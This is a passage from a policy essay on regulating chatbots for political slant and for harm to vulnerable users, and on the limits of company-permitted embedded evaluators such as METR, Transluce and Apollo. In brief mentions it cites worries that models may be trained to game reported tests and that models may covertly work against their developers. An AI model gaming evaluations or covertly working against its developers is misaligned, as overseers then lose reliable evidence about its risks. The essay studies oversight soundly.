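*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to check model graders against people. When the researchers had models classify news articles, the models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2 per cent of "Far Left" content and only 2 per cent of "Far Right" content. Comparing two answers with detailed instructions is a different and probably easier task, but these models had trouble locating the political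 centre. The researchers also concluded that a single left–right scale is not enough. A chatbot that is progressive about family life and conservative about taxes could average out as neutral even if nearly everyone objected to one of those leanings.

Both developers graded their own products, and Anthropic published its results while the government was campaigning against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) noted. Anthropic also tested Claude with its standing instructions, which ask it to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It disclosed this difference, reported that two competitors scored higher than its own models, and released its questions and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test. The FCC never offered nearly as much support for its average-viewer standard.

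A regulator could let models grade most of the answers, as long as it first had people from across the political spectrum grade several thousand of them and published the results by party. For the mother's complaint, it should use doctors who treat eating disorders rather than a cross-section of voters, because whether advice on eating less could hurt a sick girl is mostly a medical question.

### Context without a schedule

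A chatbot has no watershed, and the same answer can be harmless to one user and dangerous to another. Someone preparing for surgery may ask how long a person can safely go without food. If a girl asks the same question after ten messages about hating her body, the chatbot should take those messages into account. The relevant context is the rest of the conversation, what the developer knows about the user's age, and whether the product is a general assistant or a companion.

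Whether an answer suggests slant also depends on what the user asked for. A one-sided essay in favour of closing the border suggests slant if the user only asked how asylum works, but not if the user requested such an essay.

Testers therefore need whole conversations, but Anthropic's test covered only one reply to one short request. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) studied the political values of eight models through multi-turn role-play. Longer conversations are closer to how people use chatbots, and they give a model time to drift towards the user's opinions. They also make testing more expensive, because each one yields only one independent observation.

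The regulator can't rely on complaints to find the worst cases. The man who complained about immigration never saw what the chatbot tells people on the left. The girl may have been grateful for the tips, and her mother knew about them only because she saw the conversation. The FCC could wait for complaints about indecency because thousands of people heard each broadcast, but a chatbot regulator would have to test before anyone complained.

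### Ruling on a model that has changed

The FCC took two years to rule on the blues documentary, and the film did not change in that time. Anthropic says it regularly updates the instructions Claude receives before each conversation, and any developer can retrain a model during an investigation. The regulator should therefore require developers to keep each version of a model and its instructions for a fixed period, as Canadian stations must do with recordings.

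Before ordering any change, the regulator should repeat its test on the current version. If that version no longer makes the mistake, an order would be pointless, but a published finding could still warn other developers. The regulator should publish the standard it applied, the version it tested, the number of answers and how staff chose them, and how the raters split. It should also include some answers that passed next to similar ones that failed, as the FCC did with broadcasts in its 2001 guidance.

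If a regulator published every test question, it would help developers prepare for the next test. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the tests developers report. A regulator could publish half its questions and keep the rest secret until it replaced them. Developers can't easily dispute a test they haven't seen, so a court or an independent expert would need access to the secret half.

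### Judging the answers or the process

Testing a chatbot's answers can reveal its mistakes but not what the developer did about them. Suppose two chatbots give dangerous dieting advice equally often. One developer discovered the problem on Monday and is already fixing it, while the other has known for a year. To tell them apart, a regulator has to examine each developer's process, including the instructions it gave the people who rated answers during training, the tests it ran before release and how managers reacted to bad results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's controls on models during research, internal use and public release, and its response to incidents. A regulator could ask for records of each.

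Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Apollo tests whether models covertly work against their developers, so it worries about what a model might do inside the company long before public release. The paper also points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. This is also true of risks to vulnerable users, because a system that flags a suicidal teenager is of little use if nobody reads the flags.

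A developer can follow an excellent process and still release a slanted chatbot. Examining the process also involves officials in decisions that resemble a newsroom's, such as which raters to hire and what to tell them about abortion. The FCC would have had the same problem if it had demanded the list of people *The View* invited. For political slant, a regulator should therefore rely mainly on the chatbot's answers, which anyone can check, and let the developer decide how to correct them. The case for examining the process is stronger when the complaint is about vulnerable users, because tests can miss such rare failures and hardly anyone disputes that a chatbot should not help a girl with an eating disorder starve herself.

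Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and outside evaluators try to prove them true or false. Cotra objects that companies don't make claims precise enough to test, and that nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. She concludes that evidence should be public. Her objection is weaker for chatbots that talk to vulnerable users, because a developer could make a precise claim, such as that its model encourages self-harm in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations where the user mentions it. An evaluator who found no example in about 300,000 such conversations would have good evidence for the claim.

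### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders need access to a developer's staff and records to examine its process. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave several groups some access by agreement. These groups are mostly studying whether AI could escape human control or speed up its own development, not whether chatbots are slanted. But the terms of the agreements show what access a regulator might get if it depended on a company's consent.

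| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Any non-public information | Results on internal-only models; it can also request the removal of other non-public information | It can request the removal of confidential information; staff remarks need its confirmation or independent proof |
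| What the evaluator can still disclose | That the company removed material, and whether it mattered | The same | The same |

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access", and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto the team's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. It also disclosed that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, but without that evidence readers have to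 trust METR's judgement on the main finding.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is some evidence that METR was not captured. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, a view that a captured evaluator would have had little reason to publish.

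The arrangement still has the weaknesses that made people suspicious of the FCC and the CRTC. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) reports that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that team member's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic but acknowledged that criticising the removals could affect its future access to companies. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

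In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a building with some of them. Disclosure helps readers allow for those ties, but it doesn't give METR any authority, and the lack of authority is the hardest of Gyges's objections to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave.

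OpenAI's terms are tighter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to that. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they can see anything beyond the agreed material. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before talking in any depth with employees the company has not approved in advance. The critic Sydney Von Arx pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

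Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, is the least like an independent inspector. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked like contract work, though he welcomed the extra help. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

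These groups have technical skills that most regulators lack, but they get data only as long as the companies agree. Ofcom doesn't need that agreement, because the Online Safety Act lets it order reports from outside experts. A regulator with the same power over AI developers could appoint METR or Apollo itself, decide what they examined and receive the full report, even if the public saw a shorter one. Under the present terms, Transluce's complete findings go to a committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation.

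Evaluators with legal power might still want jobs at the companies they inspect, so they would need a waiting period before taking those jobs, as much as FCC officials do. Using tests that another team can repeat would also help. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face considered such tests important alongside access. If a second team with no ties to the developer gets the same result, the first team's ties matter much less.
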